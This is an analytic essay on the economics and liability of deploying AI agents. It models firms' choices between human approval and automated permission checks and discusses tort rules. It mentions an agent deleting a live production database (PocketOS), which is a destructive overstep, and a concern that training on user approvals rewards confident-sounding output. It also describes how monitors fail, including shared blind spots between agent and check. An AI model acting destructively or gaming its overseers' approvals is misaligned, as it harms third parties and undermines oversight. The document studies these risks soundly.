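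Hila also considers outcomes other than lock-in plausible. A stubborn minority of careful users may survive, or institutions may change the payoffs by imposing disclosure rules, audits and penalties. Discussing what counts as acceptable use can also help, especially in small groups, where people can easily talk and see the damage a careless colleague does.

The model assumes its ranking of payoffs rather than deriving it from data. It also concerns individuals, and the harm it describes is a decline in shared standards of knowledge. It includes no prices or accident victims. The model explains how careful people could get stuck in careless habits, but a firm still has to find out whether payoffs in its own market follow the same ranking.

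### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Whether competition punishes a cautious firm depends largely on who would get hurt. Trout separates "product accidents", which harm the firm's customers, from "non-product accidents", which harm third parties. Customers who expect a product to harm them will pay less for it or buy another, so the firm loses money on a dangerous product even if no court orders it to pay damages. In simple economic models, this loss can partly or wholly replace liability. Third parties aren't buying the product, so they can't put the same pressure on the firm. A precaution that protects only them raises the firm's costs without improving what it sells, so it cannot win customers.

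Trout applies this to the companies that develop AI models. Hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, annoy customers and discourage serious use. A company that eliminated them would gain a large advantage, so competition pushes developers to try. Competition gives developers much less reason to study a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

As evidence of neglect, Trout points to reports of rushed safety tests and to OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the question mentioned everyday problems such as biased decisions. This evidence fits the argument, but a company can close a team for many reasons, and Trout works for a firm that insures AI and has an interest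 in finding that markets need help.

The line between customers and strangers is also blurry. In the worked example, the $5 billion falls on people who buy from the firm's clients. They can't punish the firm directly, but they can demand refunds from the clients or stop buying from them, and the clients can then change supplier. A driver left without a car by the deletion at PocketOS could book elsewhere next time, which gave the rental firm a reason to care about PocketOS's backups.

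B prevents $4 million a year of expected loss compared with C, and costs the firm $0.84 million in profit. If the clients expect at least 21% of that $4 million to fall on them through refunds, lawsuits and lost sales, they would gain by paying the firm to use B. Below 21%, they would prefer the lower price. A person who has never bought anything from the deployer or its clients cannot put this commercial pressure on either of them, even if an agent exposes that person's medical records.

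### Other ways competition distorts care

In the simplest models of accidents and markets, competition has no effect on how careful firms are. The ten-firm example is partly consistent with this, since C's advantage over B is $0.84 million with or without rivals. In more realistic models that Trout reviews, competition does affect care, and in some cases it makes firms too careful.

Safety research often has to be paid for in advance, and a firm with a small share of the market gets little of the benefit. Suppose ten firms each lose $0.5 million a year, and a tool that costs $2 million to develop would halve those losses. A single firm would need eight years to recover the cost from its own savings, while all ten together would need less than ten months. If rivals can copy the tool for free, each firm also has a reason to wait for another to develop it.

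Firms competing for customers spend their research money on whatever attracts the most customers. That might be safety, but if new features attract more customers for the same money, firms spend less on safety than they would without that competition.

Negligence law can also distort firms' precautions when it holds different firms to the same standard of care. If courts treat B as reasonable for everyone, a firm that can review commands very cheaply has no legal reason to do more than B, even where more would be worthwhile. A firm that finds B very expensive faces the same standard, although a different precaution might suit it better.

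Customers may also judge the whole industry by its worst member, as in the ten-firm example, where they leave all the other firms after one has an accident. A careless firm then benefits from a reputation created by its careful rivals' precautions.

Good intentions do not solve every problem of this kind. Suppose each of ten well-meaning firms has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that C is safe for a particular job. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 65%. Trout discusses this as the "unilateralist's curse": the more people who can act on their own judgment, the more likely it is that the most optimistic of them will make a mistake that affects everybody.

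The threat of bankruptcy also affects how much care a firm takes. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners who go bankrupt lose their future profits as well as their current assets. If lawsuits are the main threat to the firm's survival, its owners may take more care than is best for society. If the main threat is poor earnings, spending on care brings bankruptcy closer, and they take less care than their limited assets alone would predict. In the ten-firm market, profits of $1 million a year forever are worth $20 million today at 5% interest. Including them raises the amount the firm could lose from $200 million to $220 million, which is still far too little to make it choose B.

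Firms are most likely to spend more on safety than it is worth to society when their products are close substitutes and buyers can see how safe each one is, because each firm hopes to take customers from the others.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Studies that Trout cites, including one on airlines, found that companies with low operating margins had less safe products or more injuries at work. These results fit the idea that low profits lead companies to take less care, though difficulty borrowing could also explain them. One study found that industries with fewer, larger firms invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicts this.

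### What AI companies and their buyers have done

Anthropic has tried slowing down alone. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic wanted time to improve security and make the model behave more as people intend. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

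Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping its other research, which probably has little effect on the whole field. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect.

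When one of the ten deployers moves from C to B, its own agents become less likely to cause an accident, and the expected loss to third parties falls by $4 million a year whatever its rivals do. That benefit is lost only if its customers take their work to a firm that still uses C. By contrast, when Anthropic waits, a rival may build an equally dangerous model at about the same time. But the deployer pays for its caution every year and can loosen its setting in an afternoon if profits get tight, while Anthropic's delay is a single postponement.

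Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though a single day's price can move for many reasons. The company had also done well while calling for restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that it was winning the AI race and had made a profit two quarters in a row. Amodei had written that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the company hoped to start a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety. Anthropic's success shows that a reputation for caution need not ruin a company. But an outside review estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so it was hardly slow, and a market leader can make gestures that would be too risky for a struggling rival.

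Some buyers pay for reliability. Trout describes a growing market for indemnities from AI vendors and for insurance against the failure of AI products. A vendor that offers an indemnity loses money if its product is bad, so buyers can treat the offer as some evidence of quality. So far, these indemnities and insurance policies cover small and medium-sized harm to customers, who have their own reasons to demand safety from such harm. They do little for strangers hurt in a large accident.

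Catalini and colleagues warn that reckless deployment may drive out safe deployment. But they also advise companies to treat checking as part of production and perhaps their most defensible advantage, because buyers will value results they can trust once raw output is cheap. Both outcomes could occur, in different markets.

Firms also loosen their controls for reasons that have little to do with rivals, as Gusto did when its engineers tired of permission prompts. Such a firm has a design problem that a rule binding its competitors would not fix.

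### Four things to find out about a market

A firm can estimate how quickly savings will lower prices by looking at what happened to prices after its industry's last big cost saving, such as cheaper cloud computing. Contract length also matters. If its customers have three-year fixed-price contracts, a firm at B earns $2.46 million a year until they renew, and caution costs it only some extra profit. A firm that sells monthly subscriptions may have to match its rivals' prices within weeks.

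AI could raise or lower this speed. Hadfield and Koh (*An Economy of AI Agents*, 2025) note that agents shopping on behalf of buyers can compare offers with little effort, which may intensify competition. They also describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence of the same problem in German petrol retailing after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Where prices stay high in this way, firms keep more of their savings and can better afford to be careful.

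Whether buyers can see safety depends partly on the work. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first popular AI products produced output people could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. A client can't judge that quickly whether a supplier's agents have safe access to its database. The supplier's sales records are a good place to look for evidence of whether clients consider safety. If clients ask which actions need human approval, and the firm has won or lost contracts because of its answer, B may earn the extra $0.84 million. If clients file the answer without reading it, B will earn nothing extra, however honest the firm is.

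A temporary price disadvantage does lasting damage if early adopters lock in their customers. Suppose a firm that moves to C a year after its rivals permanently loses a fifth of its customers, and with them $0.2 million of yearly profit. At 5% interest, the lost profit has a present value of $4 million, almost five times the $0.84 million the firm gave up by using B for the year. If customers can switch back easily, a firm can watch how its rivals' agents behave and follow later at little cost. Signs of lock-in are that clients need a long time to move their data, pay high fees to leave, and rarely come back once they have left.

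*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game that isolates this pressure to move first. Two companies race for a prize, and in each round an unsafe choice moves a company forward 1.5 steps and a safe one moves it 1 step. The unsafe choice always earns more in that round, but a company that has made unsafe choices may lose everything it has won when the race ends. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so a company has time to build up both a lead and a risk. The careless company in this game bears the risk itself, so a deployer whose accident would mostly hurt strangers has even less reason to hold back.

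A firm can check whether the victims would be customers by listing the worst accidents its agents could plausibly cause and who would be hurt in each. For each group of victims that doesn't buy from the firm, it can estimate what share of their loss would fall on its clients and compare that with a threshold like the 21% above. A payroll agent that sends wages to the wrong accounts hurts its clients' employees, who will immediately complain to their employers, so most of the trouble returns to the clients. An agent that leaves a weakness in widely used software may let criminals into thousands of businesses that have never heard of the firm or its clients, and hardly any of that loss would fall on the clients.

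## How to check whether firms trust agents too much or too little

The worked example has so far assumed that human reviewers stop every dangerous command they see. That is why setting A, where a person approved every action, carried no accident risk, and why B was five times safer than C. A deployer can test this assumption on its own staff. Anthropic has run a large test of this kind, and the human reviewers did badly.

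### What to measure

The easiest figure to collect is the share of actions that a person approves before the agent carries them out. It measures how much checking a firm does, but not how well the checking works.

A low refusal rate can mean either that the agent rarely attempts anything dangerous or that the reviewer isn't paying attention. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. A firm can tell the two apart by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands among the real requests and counting how many the reviewers stop. A hundred imitations give a rough estimate. If reviewers stop 14 of them, the true share they would stop is probably between 9% and 22%.

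Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call such planted errors "canaries". They also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each request while approving as many as before, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes are higher. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without doing the job better.

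Whether an action can be undone depends on the systems around the agent as well as on the action itself. Railway, for example, has a 48-hour window for undoing deletions. For each kind of action, a firm should therefore find out who could undo it and how long that would take, preferably by trying to undo one.

The firm also needs to know who bears the losses, so it can sort past mistakes and near misses by whether the loss fell, or would have fallen, on the firm, its customers or third parties. A firm that bears the losses from its own mistakes already has good reason to choose the right level of trust. Too much trust is most likely where irreversible actions that could hurt third parties go ahead with little effective checking. The typical sign of too little trust is staff spending hours approving reversible actions that could hurt only the firm.

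### How much freedom users give their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers some of these measures across millions of interactions, using two sets of records. The first, from Claude Code, shows whole sessions, but only for one product, which people use mostly for programming. The second, from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build on its models, covers thousands of customers but shows each action separately, so the researchers could not follow an agent through a whole job. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's model Claude classified the records, and the researchers could not read them to check its work. They tested the classifications on internal data where they could.

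People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action automatically approved about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and next stopping), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead watch the agent, ready to step in. That is plausible, but the reasons for the interruptions make it less reassuring. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Such interruptions help users get the work done, but they would rarely stop a mistake like the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

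The figures also compare different people. The study included only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged roughly five a day. People who use a tool that much may have trusted it more from the start.

In a sample of 998,481 actions from the API, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

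Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a firm whose agents take a million actions a year would take 8,000 irreversible ones, or about 22 a day, which suggests that careful review is practical if firms save it for those actions. The sample can't show whether disasters are rare, though. If the same firm had one large accident in 1,000 years, that would be one in 8 million irreversible actions, and a sample of a million actions of all kinds would almost certainly miss it.

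Anthropic also claims there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were giving more freedom to models they already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. METR, which tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

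The study notes that METR's figure measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, so the two durations are not directly comparable. A 50% success rate may be fine for a draft that someone will test, but not for changes to a live database. None of this evidence measures harm to third parties. It supports the claim that agents could do more work alone, but whether a firm should let them depends on what happens when they fail. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells the agents.

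### Human approval against an automated check

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would use its automated check by default for most subscribers. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. The difference suggests that people think harder about a whole plan than about one command in a long series, though they may reject a plan just because they want something else.

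To find out how many dangerous commands people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and each worked on a coding task in an environment set up for the study. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. They stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

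The published counts are enough to work out how often both failed:

| Number of dangerous commands | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People stopped 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so adding a human reviewer like these testers to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89% to 89.6%.

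The testers had no live systems or jobs at risk. An engineer guarding an employer's database might review commands more carefully, although months of harmless prompts could make that engineer less careful. Still, real reviewers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the check. The trial results also leave out how many harmless commands the check would have blocked, which is a larger gap in the evidence because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command and still be useless. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure does not separate correct blocks from false alarms.

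Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

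This comparison is weaker than the trial because users chose their own mode. Those who chose the check may have been more skilled or given the agent safer jobs. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged nearly three times as many harmless sessions under the check, the gap would appear even if the check had prevented nothing.

On team and enterprise plans, users of the automated check shipped about 25% more code changes, but this may be because keen and productive programmers adopted it first. More changes can also do harm. Google Cloud (2025) reports from a survey of software professionals that more changes lead to instability when teams lack strong automated testing and other controls. According to Scientific American, the same research found that heavier users of AI were more likely to have to withdraw changes after release.

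Anthropic has a commercial interest in all of these results, since agents that run longer without stopping do more paid work. Some outside evidence is consistent with them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks, including a set it never showed to Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were deliberate, so the figures are a poor guide to how often the check would miss an accidental error.

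### The worked example with imperfect reviewers

Suppose that human approval stops only 13.6% of accidents. Under setting A, the expected loss to third parties then rises from zero in the base example to $4.3 million a year. The loss is slightly higher under B, because its reviewers see only four out of five dangerous commands. The table compares these results with those for C, alone and with an automated check that stops 89% of accidents.

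| $ million a year | Gain minus the firm's own losses | Expected loss to third parties | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reviewers stop 13.6% | 0 | 4.32 | −4.32 |
| B, reviewers stop 13.6% of what they see | 1.5 | 4.46 | −2.96 |
| C, no check | 2.5 | 5.0 | −2.5 |
| C with the automated check | 2.5 | 0.55 | +1.95 |

Even without the automated check, C has moved from last to first among the three settings. A is now the worst for society, because it still carries the full cost of human approval but provides less than a seventh of the protection. The example measures gains against A and leaves out what the agents are worth under A, so a negative total does not mean the firm should stop using agents.

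B's reviewers see fewer requests than A's, so they may be more alert. In Anthropic's trial, people stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even 17% would be too low, because B would be better for society than C only if its reviewers stopped at least a quarter of the dangerous commands they see. A test with a hundred planted commands would usually show a firm whether its reviewers fall well short of that.

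The automated check improves society's result under C by $4.45 million a year. The firm would pay only 4% of the damage from an accident, so it gains $178,000 from the lower risk to third parties. If the check cost more than that, the firm might refuse it unless it also reduced the firm's own losses. In August, Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the check's extra computing. At that price, even a firm with little to lose has no reason to refuse the check.

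Requiring human approval of every action, in addition to the check, would wipe out the firm's $3 million of savings. It would prevent only another $28,000 a year of expected loss if the reviewers did as badly as the testers.

### Why a catastrophe may get past the check

These results assume that a success rate measured on 1,053 planted commands also holds for an accident that happens once in 1,000 years. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but a command that causes a catastrophe may look routine to anyone who does not know that the backups are on the same volume as the live data. A catastrophe may also result from several actions that each seem harmless. A check that does well on obvious single commands could do much worse in either case.

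Anthropic makes both the agent and the check, and similar training could also give them the same false belief, for example that a test environment is always separate from live data. The check would then allow a dangerous command for the same reason that the agent issued it. The trial could not detect this, because its dangerous commands were inserted for the study and did not come from the agent's own errors.

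Suppose half of possible catastrophes involve a shared mistake of this kind, and the check stops none of them. If it still stops 89% of the rest, it prevents 44.5% of accidents overall. The expected loss to third parties under C rises to $2.8 million a year, and society goes from a gain of $1.95 million to a loss of about $0.3 million. The check would have to stop 60% of accidents to do as well as B with perfect reviewers.

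Good human review could then be worth paying for again. Moving from C to B would cost $1 million a year. To prevent that much harm, B's reviewers would have to stop about 45% of the dangerous commands that reach them after passing the check. The testers stopped 5%. An engineer who knows the firm's systems and has time to read might do far better, especially when reviewing a plan, and would at least make different mistakes from the model's.

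Many firms can also make the same mistake. Human reviewers at two companies usually fail on different days and for different reasons, but thousands of companies that rely on the same check will all miss the same errors.

### Whether overseeing agents wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that human review gets worse the more people depend on agents. Their position paper builds on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice and lose track of what is going on, so they are least prepared to take over in the rare cases where it fails.

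Agents make this worse, according to the paper, because users have to judge a fast stream of plans and actions while trying to finish their own work. Many take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code must be right because it passed its tests. Developers may then worsen the problem by training models on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training can reward the model for producing more of it.

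This argument combines fatigue, which builds up over hours and may go away after a break, with loss of skill, which builds up over months or years and takes practice to reverse. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial fits fatigue, although the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest. The decline is not evidence about long-term loss of skill.

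The evidence for lasting damage is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into older kinds of automation, on programmers' accounts of losing touch with their code, and on an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these sources tracks the same reviewers of AI agents over several years.

Expert users delegate more to agents than novices do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. An instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task ended in success, with firm evidence such as passing tests, 28% to 33% of the time,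 compared with 15% for novices.

So people can delegate a lot and still have the skill to direct an agent well, at least for now. But many of these experts presumably learned their trade before agents existed, and the study could not show whether newcomers who start with agents will become as skilled. It also used a model to interpret the sessions and did not measure what happened to the work afterwards. If delegation does erode expertise, the difference between novices and everyone else suggests that firms would lose something valuable.

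Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot adapt. The users who approve less and interrupt more may already be adapting.

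Many of the remedies in the paper are sensible even if the long-term effect is small. Firms can give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Firms can also make sure that the person who approves an action does not benefit from approving it. The paper recommends automated checks so that people can focus on decisions that need judgment.

A firm may not spend enough on these remedies. If better working conditions led B's reviewers to stop 50% of dangerous commands instead of 13.6%, third parties' expected loss would fall by about $1.46 million a year. The firm's expected damages would fall by only $58,000, which is less than one more full-time reviewer costs in many countries.

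### When firms trust agents too little

A firm that ignores harm to outsiders tends to trust its agents too much. By the same logic, it may trust them too little if it cannot charge for benefits to outsiders.

Waymo, which runs robotaxis, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Passengers may pay extra for a safer ride, but pedestrians and people in other cars pay Waymo nothing for the crashes they avoid. Waymo's revenue therefore understates the benefit of its cars, and the company has less reason to expand than would be best for society.

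How much of this benefit a firm captures depends on what the agent replaces. A taxi company that already pays for its own drivers' crashes would save money by switching to safer cars. When a robotaxi replaces a trip in someone's own car, much of the saving goes to that person's insurer and to the people who would have been hurt. Waymo did the analysis itself, and it covers injury crashes, which happen often enough to measure, so it cannot rule out a rare failure that affects a whole fleet at once.

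Small changes to the worked example show the same problem. Suppose large accidents are a tenth as likely as in the base case, but C's small mistakes cost the firm $2.5 million a year instead of $0.5 million. The firm then nets about $1.5 million from B and $0.5 million from C, so it chooses B. Suppose also that the agents repair security flaws several days sooner under C than under B, which saves strangers an extra $2 million a year. Society then gains $2 million from C and $1.4 million from B. The firm is too cautious, and making it pay in full for accidents would make C even less attractive to it.

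Liability can add to this caution because a firm may have to pay for harm that its agent causes but usually pays nothing for harm that its agent could have prevented. Managers face a similar imbalance, since an agent's visible mistake can embarrass the manager who allowed it, while nobody traces a late repair to the time spent waiting for approval. Managers may therefore worry too much about small, frequent mistakes and too little about a disaster that would probably happen after they have left.

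Firms may also wait for others to use agents first, just as they may wait for a rival to develop a safety tool. The first hospital to let an agent schedule operations suffers from the early mistakes, and other hospitals can copy what works.

It is hard to tell from usage figures alone whether firms are too cautious. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* highlights the February study's finding that software engineering accounts for nearly half of agent activity on Anthropic's API. Other industries may be missing out, or their slow adoption may reflect the real difficulty of checking agents' work. People can test code by running it, whereas checking an agent's legal or medical work may take as much expertise as doing it.

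It is similarly unclear whether Google DeepMind trusts its AI too little. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that about 88% of the lab's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found that people remained involved in AI research as parts of it became automated. Few organisations know more about what these models can do, or have more to gain from automating their own work, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. The AI may have been unable to finish the changes alone, or people may have stepped in because of habit or an old rule, which would mean the lab trusts it too little. The lab could find out by looking at what those people changed.

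Other firms can test this more directly by taking jobs whose results are easy to undo, choosing half at random, and letting the agent do those without approval. They can then compare how long the two halves took, what mistakes cost to repair, and whether customers complained. The choice has to be random because managers would otherwise pick the easy jobs to go without approval. If repairs cost no more in the half done without approval, the firm can stop requiring approval for that kind of work. For irreversible actions, where a single failure could be disastrous, planted commands and rehearsed recoveries are safer tests.

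## How to set liability so that the firm pays for the risk it creates

The firm in the worked example picks C because C earns it $0.84 million a year more than B. Liability changes that choice only if it adds at least that much to the firm's cost of choosing C. Courts and legislatures can decide whether a victim has to prove carelessness, which company pays, and how much.

### Fault or no fault

Shavell published the standard comparison of negligence and strict liability in 1980. If an injurer can pay for all the harm it causes, both rules give it a reason to take proper care. Under strict liability it pays for every accident, so it takes each precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under negligence it takes the care that courts require, because it then owes nothing. The rules differ in how much of the risky activity they lead the injurer to take on. Under negligence, a careful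 firm doesn't pay for accidents that happen despite its care, so it can ignore them when it decides how much work to give its agents.

Suppose a firm rich enough to pay for any accident uses B, which courts accept as reasonable care. It could give its agents a second batch of work that would save it $0.6 million a year but add $1 million a year to third parties' expected loss. Under strict liability the firm wouldn't assign the work, because it would have to pay for the added loss. Under negligence it would, and society would lose $0.4 million a year. A negligence suit is unlikely to correct this because, as the law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, not deploying a system doesn't count as a reasonable precaution under current American law.

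If the extra work also saved strangers $0.7 million a year, perhaps because the agents fix security flaws sooner, society would gain $0.3 million. Under strict liability the firm would still refuse the work, since it pays for the harm and receives nothing for the benefit. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly for this reason in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. The article is about companies that develop and release AI models, and the benefits of those models can spread very widely. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in software may help attackers but help defenders more. The argument is weaker for a deployer whose agents mostly save its own staff time.

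Victims can sometimes prevent harm too. A driver with a printed booking confirmation would have had less trouble at the rental counter after the PocketOS deletion. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, explains that pure strict liability gives victims no financial reason to take such steps, while negligence makes them bear the losses that occur even when the injurer was careful. Courts can restore some of the incentive under either rule by reducing a careless victim's award. Victims' incentives matter little when the victims are strangers who don't know an agent is involved.

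Despite these differences, the firm with $200 million picks C under either rule, because it would prefer B only if it had to pay more than $1.25 billion per accident under strict liability, or $1 billion under negligence. Ramakrishnan counts negligence's stronger effect near insolvency as another point in its favour.

### What counts as reasonable care

American courts can judge a precaution by the Hand test, named after Judge Learned Hand. As Herbosch describes it, a firm is liable only if preventing the harm would have cost less than the expected harm. In the worked example, moving from C to B costs $1 million a year and prevents $4 million of expected loss, so a firm at C is negligent. Moving from B to A would cost another $1.5 million and prevent only $1 million of expected loss, so a firm at B is not negligent.

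These answers depend on how good the reviewers are. If they do as badly as the testers in Anthropic's trial, B prevents only about $0.5 million more in harm a year than C and still costs $1 million. A firm that chose C would then pass the test, although one that ran C without an automated check would probably fail it. A judge would have to work this out years after the accident, with little evidence about how likely it had been.

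Courts can also look at what careful firms usually do, but that changes quickly in this field. A firm that kept manual approval after Claude Code's default changed in August 2026 might later have to explain why it hadn't switched to the automated check. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, norms for reasonable safety practice are still emerging, which makes negligence harder to prove. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

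Victims also have to prove that the carelessness caused their loss. Suppose the $5 billion accident happens under C, and a court decides that the firm should have used B. With perfect reviewers, B would have stopped four in five such accidents, so the victims can show that it would probably have prevented theirs. With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, it would have stopped only about one in nine, so the victims would get nothing under the usual standard of proof.

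Herbosch suggests borrowing a solution from medical malpractice. When a doctor fails to give a treatment that works only some of the time, courts can award the patient a share of the loss equal to the chance of recovery that the error took away. In this example, a one-in-nine chance would entitle the victims to about $540 million. The firm has only $200 million, so it would lose all of it either way.

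Ramakrishnan would make carelessness easier to prove when an AI model plainly malfunctions. A jury could find against the developer on the evidence of the malfunction alone, and in a stronger version the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly argues in Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the software. The same inference seems fair when an agent deletes a live database during a routine job.

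A victim who must prove carelessness has a reason to investigate how a company made its decisions, and the resulting publicity can hurt the company more than the damages do. Easier proof weakens that reason, though Ramakrishnan thinks victims would mostly keep investigating because evidence of serious wrongdoing raises the award. Early suits against OpenAI already allege in detail that it rushed its safety tests.

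Ramakrishnan is more worried that liability discourages developers from investigating their own risks, because whatever they find can become evidence against them. Deployers have the same problem. If a firm plants a hundred fake commands to test its reviewers and learns that they stop only 14, the result is useful to the firm, but a plaintiff could later use it in court. A court could reduce this problem by treating a failure to test as careless in itself, so that firms would gain no legal protection by avoiding tests.

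Even a clearly careless firm may owe third parties nothing. Ramakrishnan points out that American negligence law protects people against purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. The worked example assumes a court would make the firm pay for all the harm, but most of the harm from a $5 billion software failure would be lost sales, missed bookings and wasted time. If a court excluded those losses, the firm might pay far less than its $200 million. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to cases in which a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as fraud. An alternative in the same article, covering behaviour that violates clear safety expectations, fits an accidental deletion better.

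Finally, accidents still happen at B, and under negligence the firm never pays for them. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk. It may be adequate for deterrence alone, since B is worth having, but it isn't adequate for the people who lose the money, because the firm doesn't compensate them.

### Charging the developer or the deployer

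Economists usually want to place liability on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Herbosch argues that this is generally the developer, which chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread their cost over all its customers. But a deployer that understands an agent's limits and relies on it anyway should be held responsible for that decision. For example, a doctor who knows how often an AI tool makes mistakes shouldn't be able to put all the blame on the company that built it.

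Harm to the deployer itself needs less attention from the law than harm to other people. A client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool can check its work more carefully or stop using it, and bears the loss if they do neither. Herbosch therefore thinks the developer's main duty to such a client is to give accurate information about what the tool can and can't do. A patient who doesn't know that software read their scan, or a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car, didn't choose to use the AI, so liability has to protect them by changing what the developer and deployer do.

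Herbosch would treat poor training data like a faulty part from a factory, making developers strictly liable when it causes an agent to perform badly. Under current American law, courts would usually treat such data as a design flaw, so they would still have to consider reasonable care. Negligence would remain the rule for deployers that know the risks and use an agent recklessly.

The worked example supports some division of liability between the developer and the deployer, because each controls different precautions. Only the deployer can choose B over C or limit what its agents can access. The developer is better placed to improve the model and build a good automated check. If only the developer were liable, the deployer would have no reason to leave C. With liability only on the deployer, the developer would improve its check only as far as customers paid for it.

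A developer's contract with the firm can give the firm a reason to choose the safer setting. Suppose the law makes a wealthy developer pay the $4.8 billion per accident that the firm can't pay. The developer then expects to pay $4.8 million a year if the firm uses C and $0.96 million if it uses B. If the developer can see which setting the firm uses, it can charge $3.84 million a year more for C, and the firm switches to B to save the money. Otherwise, the developer has to charge the same price for both, and the firm stays at C.

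Developers can sometimes see whether users approve every action automatically. Anthropic, for example, measured how often Claude Code users did this. A developer that gives its model away for others to run on their own machines usually can't see it. Axios describes open models hosted in the cloud as an especially hard case for dividing responsibility.

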